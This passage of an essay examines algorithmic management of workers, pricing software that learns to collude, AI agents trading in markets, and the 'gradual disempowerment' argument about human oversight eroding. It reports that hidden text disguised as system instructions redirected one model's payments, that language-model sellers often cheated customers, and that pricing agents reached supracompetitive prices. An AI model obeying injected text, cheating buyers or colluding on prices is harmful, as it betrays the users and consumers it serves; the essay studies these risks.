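Software can also take over decisions about output. In the 1980s the headquarters of the cookie chain Mrs. Fields ran an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from experts. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the system used forecasts of customer traffic to work out when each shop should mix dough and bake, which varieties to promote, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said that managers were responsible for carrying out the plan rather than making it.

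Walmart did something similar with stock. From 1987 it linked its stores by satellite to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, where staff could see sales of each item as they happened. By 1991 its Retail Link system was generating orders to restock each store and sharing sales data with suppliers. Managers at headquarters decided which items each store would carry and how much of each. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example, a shopkeeper might once have been the only person who knew that a customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but an executive at headquarters can now see it in the sales records.

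In these two chains, headquarters staff using software took over decisions from people in shops. Amazon went further and handed many headquarters decisions to the software itself. In the early 2010s, the company's retail managers still forecast demand, ordered stock and negotiated with suppliers. Under an initiative known internally as "Hands off the Wheel", software took over most of the forecasting and ordering, and Amazon expected managers not to override the software. The managers moved to other work, such as designing products for the system.

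Software also manages work in Amazon's warehouses. Kellogg and colleagues describe a "chaotic storage algorithm" that puts goods wherever there is room. This saves space, but when the system broke down, workers had no way to find items. In 2025, when Amazon had about a million warehouse robots, it added DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates their movement. Amazon expected it to cut the robots' travel time by 10%. A floor manager may be free to switch such a system off, but she would have to stop shipping orders until it was back on.

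In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) found that letting merchants overrule a tool that chose which parts to stock reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. But for products whose sales were still growing, the merchants' changes increased profitability. A tool that learns from past sales has little data on a new part, while a merchant may have heard mechanics asking for it. The best rule for this retailer would therefore let merchants overrule the tool on new parts, then remove that authority as sales data accumulated.

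### How common the tools are

The best international figures come from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, which summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. The survey covered 15 uses of software, from allocating schedules to keeping a leaderboard of workers' performance. The European column below averages France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

| Share of firms with tools to | United States | Europe | Japan |
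|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Do any of these | 90% | 79% | 40% |

American firms also use more of the tools. According to the OECD, 76% of managers in the United States reported using ten or more of the 15, while European firms most often used between three and five. Across all six countries, more firms used software to reward good performance (23%) than to sanction poor performance (14%).

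The OECD survey counts any tool that partly automates a manager's task, even if it only collects data, so software that records when people arrive would qualify. The results therefore don't show that AI manages nine in ten American workplaces. They also don't show how often managers depart from a tool's recommendations.

About 60% of managers thought they made better decisions with the tools, because they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. But nearly two-thirds of users had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. Almost as many worried about workers' health. American managers tended to think the tools reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Workers were not surveyed, so it is unclear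 whether they share these views.

### Effects on output, hours and injuries

Workers sometimes prefer software to a human supervisor. Bing Bai and colleagues ran a field experiment in a Chinese warehouse, where some workers received their lists of items to collect from an algorithm and others from a person. Those who received lists from the algorithm rated the process about one standard deviation fairer and picked items 16% to 18% faster. A likely reason is that workers suspect a person handing out lists of saving the easy ones for friends. The experiment changed who assigned the work but did not add the constant scoring or automatic dismissal that make other systems unpopular.

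Warehouse workers also have information the software lacks. Jiankun Sun and colleagues (2022) found that packers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages, either because they saw a better way to pack the box or because the recommended arrangement was too fiddly and they switched to a larger box. The researchers built a program that predicted when packers would switch and offered them a larger box from the start. In a randomised trial, this reduced switching among the targeted packages from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut their packing time by 4.5%.

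Kesavan and colleagues ran an experiment in 28 stores of the clothing chain Gap, some of which gave staff more regular shifts and let them swap shifts through an app. In those stores, sales rose by 3.3% and hours worked fell by 1.8%, so productivity rose by about 5%. Much of the instability in Gap's schedules came from late changes that headquarters made to deliveries and promotions, although retailers often justify last-minute scheduling as a response to unpredictable customers. A scheduling program cannot correct the instability that headquarters causes if it treats those changes as fixed.

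Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Warehouses with robots had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones. Workers walk and lift less when robots bring them the shelves, but they repeat the same movements more often and usually have to meet higher targets. Because the robots and higher targets arrived together, the study cannot separate their effects. If the targets cause most of the minor injuries, Amazon could prevent many of them by lowering the targets in its software, though work would be somewhat slower.

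### Automated decisions and the law

European law has restricted decisions like Ana's suspension since 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision in some cases, for example when a contract makes it necessary, but the person affected must then be able to contest it and have a human intervene.

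In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under these rules. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority examined temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings, and classed them as automated because no human had taken part. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the software looked for signs such as unnecessary detours, and that the incidents date from 2018 to 2022.

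Uber plans to appeal. It denies that it ever automated a permanent deactivation, and argues that the fine is disproportionate because the company deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover. A penalty based on 126 drivers' lost earnings would have been small enough for a company of that size to ignore.

The word "solely" leaves a gap in Article 22, since a company can add an employee who approves whatever the software proposes. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* therefore argues for continuous checks on whether human control works, because oversight that fails could leave people worse off. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is more specific about what the human must do:

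- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.
- The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.
- Workers can ask for an explanation of important decisions and for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks.

Platforms must also tell workers in writing about automated systems by their first working day, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins notes, and again before changes that affect their working conditions. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. The directive presumes that people are employees if the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The main rules on algorithms also protect self-employed couriers, but not most warehouse staff, because a warehouse is not a labour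 platform.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. A directive mainly binds governments, so a courier in Berlin generally cannot enforce it against a private platform until Germany passes a law, though she can already rely on the GDPR.

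The United States has no general federal equivalent. The OECD describes American regulation as a patchwork of agency enforcement and state and local rules. In 2025 California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that it covered even harmless tools. The state's privacy regulations are narrower. From January 2027 they are due to require larger businesses to notify workers when software replaces human judgement in decisions about hiring, pay, work assignments or dismissal. Workers can often opt out, but not if the employer offers a proper appeal to a human. An older California law requires large warehouses to disclose their quotas and forbids quotas that leave no time for breaks.

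### The software or the employer?

One view is that this software only transmits the employer's control. Kellogg and colleagues consistently describe algorithms as tools that employers use, like the many earlier technologies that managers adopted to get more value from labour. Somebody at the platform chose the threshold of 4.6 and could restore Ana's account tonight by lowering it to 4.5. The platform also keeps the money that the system saves. When the Dutch authority found fault with automated deactivations, it fined Uber, as it would have if a careless manager had made the same decisions.

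The opposite view starts from the fact that nobody at the platform decided to suspend Ana or knows that it happened. A company that sets a fixed threshold at least knows the rule, but one that uses machine learning may know only the goal and not how the system weighs the evidence. Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company where a model recommended which customers to pursue without showing its reasons. The salespeople, who lived on commission and often disagreed with the model, only pretended to comply. The company relied on the model's judgement over theirs and eventually fired many of them. Fabian Ferrari and Mark Graham, of the Fairwork research project, allow for both views when they write that algorithms "exert and mediate power". In their view, platforms use algorithms to govern workforces scattered over many places.

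The two views are partly about different decisions. The software determines whether Ana gets a particular order or loses her account, and she cannot override it, so it has real authority over her evening. The platform sets the targets and the threshold and chooses whether to use the software at all, so it controls the system that manages her. Most of today's evidence at this level supports the first view, that the platform is in control, because companies have changed pay formulas, shift rules and deactivation policies when courts or profits gave them a reason.

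That control depends on the company knowing what its system does. Deliveroo's software could have penalised strikers without the company intending it, because a system that counts absences regardless of the reason treats a courier on strike the same as one who overslept. Once a court had pointed this out, the company could change the rule. A learned model would have been harder to correct if it had used some other sign of a likely striker, such as how often a courier messaged colleagues.

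The formal employer may have less control over the work than either the platform or its software. Some food-delivery couriers in Germany are employed by subcontractors but get their orders from the platform's app. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, has suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly, and *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports the idea. A courier could then take a complaint about the app to an employer that can change it.

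## Prices, credit and capital: allocation by algorithm

A regulator can order Uber to change its software because one company owns it. But no single company controls the price of petrol in a city or how much credit its bakeries get. Those result from many separate choices, and software now makes a growing number of them. Each program is designed to serve its owner's goal, yet together they can produce an outcome that none of the owners asked for.

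### Learning to charge more

Suppose Rosa and Tom run competing bakeries, and each can charge $3 or $4 for the same loaf. The table shows their daily profits, with Rosa's first.

| | Tom charges $3 | Tom charges $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa charges $3 | $100, $100 | $190, $40 |
| Rosa charges $4 | $40, $190 | $150, $150 |

On any single day, Rosa earns more by charging $3, whatever Tom does. The same is true for him, so they each charge $3 and make $100. If both charged $4, they would each make $150, but agreeing on that price would be illegal in most countries.

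Rosa and Tom may not need an agreement to keep prices high if they compete every day. Suppose both charge $4, and Rosa cuts her price on Monday. On Tuesday both charge $3, and on Wednesday both go back to $4. Rosa makes $290 over Monday and Tuesday, instead of the $300 she would have made by staying at $4. The threat of one day at the lower price is enough to stop her from cutting, provided she values a dollar of profit on Tuesday at more than 80 cents on Monday.

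In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether pricing software would learn to collude by itself. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each situation. In the main experiment, two programs chose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices they had both charged in the previous round. Each program's table therefore covered 225 situations and held 3,375 estimates.

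The program corrects one estimate at a time. Suppose Rosa's program puts the value of charging $4, after both bakeries charged $4, at $2,400. It charges $4 again and earns $150. If it gives new information a weight of 15% and values the next day's profit at 95% of today's, the new estimate is

0.85 × 2,400 + 0.15 × (150 + 0.95 × 2,400) = 2,404.50.

The true value of earning $150 every day is $3,000, so the program needs hundreds of corrections to get close. It also has to try prices at random, especially early on, to find out what happens.

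Calvano and colleagues gave the pricing programs no knowledge of the market, no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate. Across a wide range of settings, the programs' average profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When one program cut its price, the other punished it by temporarily lowering its own price, and both then gradually returned to high prices. With three or four sellers, the effect was smaller but still substantial.

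High prices alone do not show collusion, since a program that learns badly may also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested cases where punishment could not work. Programs with no memory of past prices gained little. Programs set to value the next period's profit at only 35% of the current one made 16% of the possible gain, most of which could have come from rounding in the list of available prices.

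The programs learned very slowly. In a typical setting they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which is more than 2,300 years for a bakery that changes its price once a day, or 590 days for a website that changes it every minute. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning finds collusive strategies too slowly to matter to a firm. But prices in the experiment started to rise long before the programs settled down, and a company could train its program in a simulation first, though it would need a good guess about how its rivals' programs behave.

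### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report their prices to a public database, so a program can detect a competitor's price cut at once. Pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs.

Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use such software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes a day or faster reactions to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such signs appeared within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017. A station might adopt software because its profits were already changing, so they used adoption by the rest of its brand to predict its own adoption.

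Clark and Ershov's 2023 summary, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, reports that adopting algorithmic pricing raised fuel stations' margins by about 15%. The effect was much weaker at stations without a local competitor. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and were then almost 40% higher than in places where none did. For a station that makes 10 cents a litre, a 40% increase would add about 4 cents.

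If the software had simply forecast demand better, it should also have helped stations with no competitor, or whose competitors had not adopted it. The pattern therefore suggests weaker competition, as does the finding that, where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow a price rise.

This is the best evidence from a real market, but it doesn't establish that separate programs learned to coordinate. Harrington (2024) points out that many German stations bought software from one supplier, a2i Systems. Its program might have kept prices high because of how the supplier designed it, or because it used data from several stations. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to find out which stations use which software. They also suggest testing how a program responds to a rival's price cut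 before it is released. It would be a concern if the program punished the cut and later returned to the old price, but a program that keeps charging a high price while losing customers has probably just learned badly.

### Landlords who use the same software

RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents for apartments. According to lawsuits by tenants and the Justice Department, the software based these recommendations on confidential data from competing landlords. If so, the landlords would not need to talk to one another to coordinate rents, because the software already had data on what each was charging.

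RealPage settled the Justice Department's case in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to stop using competitors' private data when recommending rents, and to train its models on that data only once it is at least a year old. It also agreed to remove features that limited price cuts, and to accept a monitor. Landlords agreed to pay more than $140 million to settle a separate class action by tenants. The settlements did not establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much.

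Hotel guests in Las Vegas lost a similar case in August 2025, when a federal appeals court held that hotels had not restrained trade merely by buying the same pricing software. The guests no longer claimed that the hotels had pooled confidential data through it. American law can therefore deal with software that shares confidential data between competitors, but it has more trouble with programs like those of Calvano and colleagues, which use only public prices and involve no agreement.

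### Language models as sellers

Fisher (2025) describes how research has moved on from Q-learning to pricing agents built on language models. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Sara Fish and colleagues in which independent language-model agents also reached prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless phrases in the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went.

Other markets of AI agents have produced unusually low prices. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested AI sellers who know more than their customers about what the customers need, as car mechanics often do. Prices were mostly between 2.7 and 4.7 units, compared with 5.2 to 5.8 in an earlier experiment with people. But AI sellers told to pursue their own interest, or given no goal at all, often cheated at almost every opportunity. Human sellers also cheated a lot, though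 less uniformly.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a platform where AI agents bid for small jobs. When the platform published the winning prices, the agents undercut one another and prices fell. Public prices may have had the opposite effect in Germany because only two or three petrol stations compete in some places, so each can punish a rival for cutting its price. Punishing one bidder among ten is much harder.

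### Who gets a loan

Automated lending usually starts with a prediction. Suppose the hairdresser next to Rosa applies for $10,000. Software collects her credit history and bank records, and a model estimates the chance that she won't repay. If the lender would earn $800 from a repaid loan and lose $6,000 on a default, it breaks even when the chance of default is about 12%, so it approves the loan if the model's estimate is below that.

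The lender's staff choose the cut-off and can change it, but the model determines which side of it the applicant falls on. Upstart, an American company that arranges personal loans for banks and investors, says it fully automates more than 90% of them. But a company that wants $50 million for a factory will still deal with bankers who read its accounts and negotiate terms.

European law recognises that a credit score can determine whether someone gets a loan, even if a bank employee signs the letter. In a 2023 case about Schufa, Germany's main credit agency, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real authority as well as formal authority.

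Lenders' models can also affect one another without any contact between the lenders. If defaults rise among bakeries, each model may raise its estimate of the risk. Rosa's bank then refuses to renew her bakery's overdraft, another lender turns her away for the same reason, and she closes a business that could have survived with credit. Her default enters the data and appears to confirm the higher risk estimates. Human loan officers can cause the same spiral, but automated lenders can all tighten their terms on the same afternoon.

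### The crash of May 2010

High-frequency firms, whose computers can buy and sell within fractions of a second, account for around half of US share trading by most estimates. On 6 May 2010, the interaction between these traders and a much simpler program helped cause the "flash crash".

According to the official investigation, an investment fund wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts, then quickly sold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. For example, if such resales raise volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program goes from selling 900 a minute to 2,700, although no new investor wants to buy.

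In one 14-second period, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their net holdings rose by only about 200. Hadfield and Koh note that automated traders could bear less risk than traditional market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, so they could not absorb so much selling. Shares lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes but recovered most of it the same day.

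The algorithms probably made the crash worse but were not its only cause. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and a British trader later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel. None of the programs was designed to crash the market, and each might have worked well on a calmer day.

The exchange's software stopped the fall in the futures market by pausing trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers had come back and prices began to recover. Exchanges call this kind of pause a circuit breaker. Under current US rules, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 halts share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Separate rules pause trading in a single share if its price moves too far from its recent average.

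A circuit breaker overrides traders without choosing a price for them. It gives people time to check whether there is any news and whether they want to buy. That helps when buyers have briefly disappeared, but it can't stop a fall caused by bad news. In March 2020 the US breakers halted trading on four days, and prices kept falling because of the pandemic. Pauses can also cause confusion. On one day in August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 of them, and traders struggled to value funds when they could not trade some of the shares those funds held.

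### Trading shares and investing in companies

In 2010, a person decided that the fund should sell the futures, and the program controlled only when and how fast to sell them. Much algorithmic trading works this way. If a pension fund decides to buy a million shares in a bakery chain, software may split the order into thousands of small purchases over a day to avoid pushing up the price.

The bakery chain also gets no money from those purchases, because the pension fund pays whoever owned the shares before. The chain gets new capital when it borrows, keeps some of its profit, or sells new shares. Trading affects this indirectly, through the share price. To raise $80 million, the chain has to issue 4 million shares if they trade at $20 and 5 million if they trade at $16, so at the lower price its existing owners give up a larger part of the company.

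Some funds let models choose what to own, and those models influence which companies can raise money cheaply. Index funds follow simple rules, usually holding each company in proportion to its market value. In the United States, passive funds, including index funds, have held more money than actively managed funds since about the end of 2023, but a committee or a published formula determines what goes into the index. High-frequency firms may account for half of trading, but they make very few decisions about where capital goes, since they often sell a share seconds after buying it.

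### AI agents on both sides of the counter

Shopping agents could allocate ordinary goods in a similar way. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some AI agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. The largest version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

A customer might want a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music. If she values that at $22 and her AI agent buys it for $10, she gains $12. If the agent pays $9 at a restaurant without music, she loses $9, because a purchase that misses any requirement is worth nothing to her. So the agent has to ask questions as well as compare prices.

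Some models came close to the best possible result when they were given the three businesses that best matched the request. They did worse when they had to search by keyword. When the list of results grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were listed.

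Every model also favored the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. A restaurant in such a market would gain more by answering quickly than by improving its food. Some models were also easy to trick. Text hidden in a business's description and made to look like system instructions often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments, but almost never affected Claude Sonnet 4.5.

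These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may shop better. The market's operator could also fix part of the problem by holding all offers until a deadline and showing them together. The strongest models in the test were hardly affected by a business's position in a list, so they might compare offers fairly if they saw them all at once.

Double auctions, in which buyers and sellers post bids and offers at the same time, reach an efficient price surprisingly fast in experiments with people. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated some of the classic experiments with language models. Prices approached the efficient level more slowly or not at all, so the traders missed more of the possible gains from trade. A market that works well for people may need new rules when AI agents use it.

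Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents traded real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and Anthropic gave each of them a budget of $100. Their agents then bargained without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

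Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model without knowing it. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more as a seller than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was only $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so a person whose agent keeps losing a few dollars may have no reason to look for a better one.

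### A town run by agents

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 AI agents in a simulated version of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food and talked to one another, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. The town had 762 businesses and other places, and the software tracked every rupee. The researchers analysed 91 runs, most covering two simulated weeks and one covering 26 weeks.

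In one comparison, tourist arrivals rose from one every two hours to six an hour. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high, because 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much. In a real town, busy owners would probably raise prices or pay more to attract staff. Here owners changed only about 0.3% of the 3,981 prices. Total wages rose by only 3%, so their share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%.

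Regmi and colleagues conclude that the money stayed with the firms. Owners could serve more tourists without changing wages or prices, and nothing forced them to reconsider either one. In each run, agents set a price only about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions. The researchers did not test whether a reminder that higher wages were possible would have changed the outcome.

Households given money directly did not spend much of it either. In another set of runs, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each and still had 97% of it thirteen days later. People typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. But studies of people often cover several months, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

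Some of the failure comes from the design. The town started with menus that stayed the same unless an owner changed them, and the agents ran on fairly small open models. When the researchers switched to a different model and changed nothing else, median wealth fell by 23% and agents moved up and down the wealth ranking more often. Removing the agents' memories had no detectable effect.

The replacement changed all 100 agents at once, which is unlikely in a real town. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, is more realistic because it gives 20 of its 100 agents a different model and leaves the other 80 alone. Even so, such experiments are better at revealing possible problems than at predicting real prices or wages. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, surveyed simulated economies and found few whose economic mechanisms anyone had validated.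 *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) found that a simulation can produce precise-looking prices even when its sellers don't respond properly to incentives. In its test market, stronger incentives to make money did not consistently raise profits.

### What agents might do to markets and firms

Agents that compare every seller in seconds should make it harder for sellers to overcharge. Hadfield and Koh expect buyers to save money this way, but warn that errors shared by many agents could distort prices. If most agents buy too much rye bread because they share a bias, or because a seller has learned to manipulate them, the price rises and bakers plan for demand that doesn't exist.

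Bargaining between AI agents could also fail even when a deal would benefit both sides. Suppose Rosa would sell an oven for anything above $600 and Tom would pay up to $1,000, so a deal creates $400 of value. Each might instruct an agent to hold out for at least $300 of it. Either instruction works well against an ordinary opponent, but together they demand more than $400, so no deal is possible. People have always been able to send a stubborn negotiator, but it is easier to build an agent and set exactly how stubborn it is.

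Hadfield and Koh also expect AI to weaken some limits on firm size, since copies of an AI could share what they learn and might not shirk. In one model they describe, falling coordination costs have little effect at first, then suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms that operate in many industries. These firms could still compete fiercely, so consumers wouldn't necessarily lose.

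Chiu and colleagues found a related effect in their simulated job market. Because AI workers can do several jobs at once, those with the best reputations took most of the work. This happened even when the agents made their choices at random, so it came from the market's rules rather than any agent's strategy. Having more kinds of jobs, with a separate reputation for each, spread the work much more evenly.

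### Does an outcome nobody chose count as control?

These outcomes can be argued to amount to AI control because software determines them. If software sets the price at every petrol station in a town, drivers pay that price whether or not anyone meant them to pay more. An owner who cuts his price by hand gains little, because the other stations' programs match it at once. In the flash crash, people could not have intervened trade by trade. In the simulated town, a different model produced a different distribution of wealth under the same rules.

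The argument against calling this control is that controlling an outcome means being able to steer it. No program in the flash crash could have steered the market to a smaller crash, and no agent in Pokhara could have raised the town's wages. Human markets also produce results nobody wants, such as bank runs, and we don't usually say the depositors were in control. Owners still set the programs' goals and keep the profits. People also write the market's rules, and they can change the results by pausing trading or forbidding software to use a competitor's secrets.

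I find the case against calling it AI control more convincing for the crash and the town, because people lost some control over what happened but no AI gained the ability to decide it. The pricing programs are a harder case, since they bring the price back up after someone cuts it. A thermostat controls a room's temperature in the same limited sense, by correcting any departure from a setting, and it needs no desires to do so.

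The pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment found their prices by trial and error, without a person choosing them. Sellers could still switch such programs off, but they would have little reason to because the programs make them money. The people most likely to override such a price are therefore competition authorities, who must first find out that the programs are keeping it high.

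## How control could shift without being handed over

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that whole societies could end up like the sellers who never switch off a profitable pricing program. No AI would need to seize anything. People would keep their formal authority, including their votes, shares and board seats. But they would lose their real authority, because AI systems would make so many of the decisions that people could do little to change the results.

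The argument is that control could shift in four steps: firms that delegate to AI faster beat firms that don't, checking the AI's work becomes too expensive, people lose the skills to manage without it, and going back becomes too expensive. If any of these steps doesn't happen, people may delegate a great deal and still stay in control.

### Influence through wages and shopping

People sometimes steer the economy on purpose, by boycotting a company, going on strike or refusing to work in an industry they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues think people have more influence, though less visibly, through ordinary work and spending. Companies need workers, so they have to pay them, and the workers spend their pay on what they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

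If AI does most of the work, people have less influence as workers and as customers. A strike doesn't stop a bakery that can bake without its staff, and bakers who have lost their wages buy less.

This could happen without anyone becoming poorer. Suppose an economy grows from $100 billion a year to $1,000 billion, while household spending grows from $70 billion to $140 billion. Households can buy twice as much, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 14%. Most producers now serve other customers, such as AI-run companies that want data centres. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if those companies outbid people for land and energy until households can't afford what they need.

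But the companies that do the rest of the spending have owners. If those owners are people who could instead take the profits and spend them on houses and bread, the 14% figure understates human influence. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether owning a company still means controlling it.

A government could also tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this only moves the problem to the state. A government funded by taxes on wages needs a population that is educated and willing to pay, but one funded by taxes on AI companies could neglect its citizens with fewer consequences, as oil states can. Oil money doesn't always have this effect. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because its institutions were already strong.

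### When checking becomes the slow part

Suppose a bank takes nine hours to prepare a loan and one hour to review it. An AI that prepares loans 100 times as fast cuts the total from ten hours to about 1.1, and the review then takes more than 90% of the time. An even faster AI would hardly help, but dropping the review would cut the total to about five minutes. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the part of a process nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole.

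In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) apply the law to the companies that develop AI. They quote Anthropic's estimate that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of the time waiting for human input. Scientists describe a milder version of the problem. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but that they also had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and needed more help verifying output.

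A slow review may still be worth keeping. Suppose each review costs the bank $50, and one loan in 50 contains a mistake that would cost it $2,000. The review saves an average of $40 a loan, so the bank gains $10 a loan by dropping it. If one loan in 20 contained such a mistake, the review would save $100, and a rival that dropped it would lose $50 a loan. Competition therefore rewards companies for leaving an AI's decisions unchecked only where the AI makes few expensive mistakes or somebody else pays for them. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan to a sound business, the business bears most of the loss, so the bank has much less reason to check refusals.

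Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become good enough that firms with strict human oversight fall behind in most kinds of business. This competitive pressure could start before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business while their human members mostly pass on the AI's suggestions, the work could drift away from what people would have chosen, even though people still hold every job.

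### An AI good enough to stop watching

Athey and colleagues adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to show how a better AI can make people less attentive. An employee and an AI both try to find out what a set of projects is worth. The AI succeeds with a given probability, at no extra cost. The employee's chance of success depends on how hard she works. If the AI has the final say, her work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so a better AI gives her less reason to work hard. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel".

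With one simple formula for the cost of effort, the employee's chance of success is exactly 1 − E. As before, B is what the employer's favourite project is worth to the employer, and α is the fraction of that value the employee's favourite would bring. The employer's expected return is then

EB + (1 − E)²αB.

The first part is the return when the AI finds the answer, and the second is the return when only the employee does. The table shows the results when B is 100 and α is 0.9.

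| AI's chance of success | Employee's chance of success | Employer's expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90 |
| 20% | 80% | 77.6 |
| 60% | 40% | 74.4 |
| 80% | 20% | 83.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 90.9 |
| 100% | 0% | 100 |

An AI that succeeds 60% of the time leaves this employer worse off than having no AI, and the employer breaks even only when the AI succeeds about 89% of the time. At 90%, the employer is only 0.9 better off, but the employee, who used to find every answer, now finds one in ten. A company that already has a mediocre AI would gain by improving it, so it may keep moving down the table without considering the top row.

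An organisation should prefer a weaker AI, or none, when no near-perfect AI is available, employees want much the same as the organisation does, and their effort drops sharply as the AI improves. The organisation can also give an employee the final say. If the AI succeeds 60% of the time and the project it recommends is worth half as much to her as her own favourite, she works harder to avoid settling for it. Her chance of success rises from 40% to 70%, and the employer's return rises from 74.4 to 81. In some cases, the best choice in the model is even what Athey and colleagues call an "antagonistic" AI, whose bias employees dislike so much that they work to avoid its recommendations.

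These numbers are too favourable to the employee, because the formula assumes that she always succeeds when she works alone. If she succeeded only half the time, every improvement in the AI would raise the employer's return. So before holding back a better AI, a company would need to know how well its staff do without it. The main model also assumes that the AI looks for the employer's favourite project. If the AI pursued something else, an inattentive employee would be less likely to notice.

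### Approving what the AI suggests

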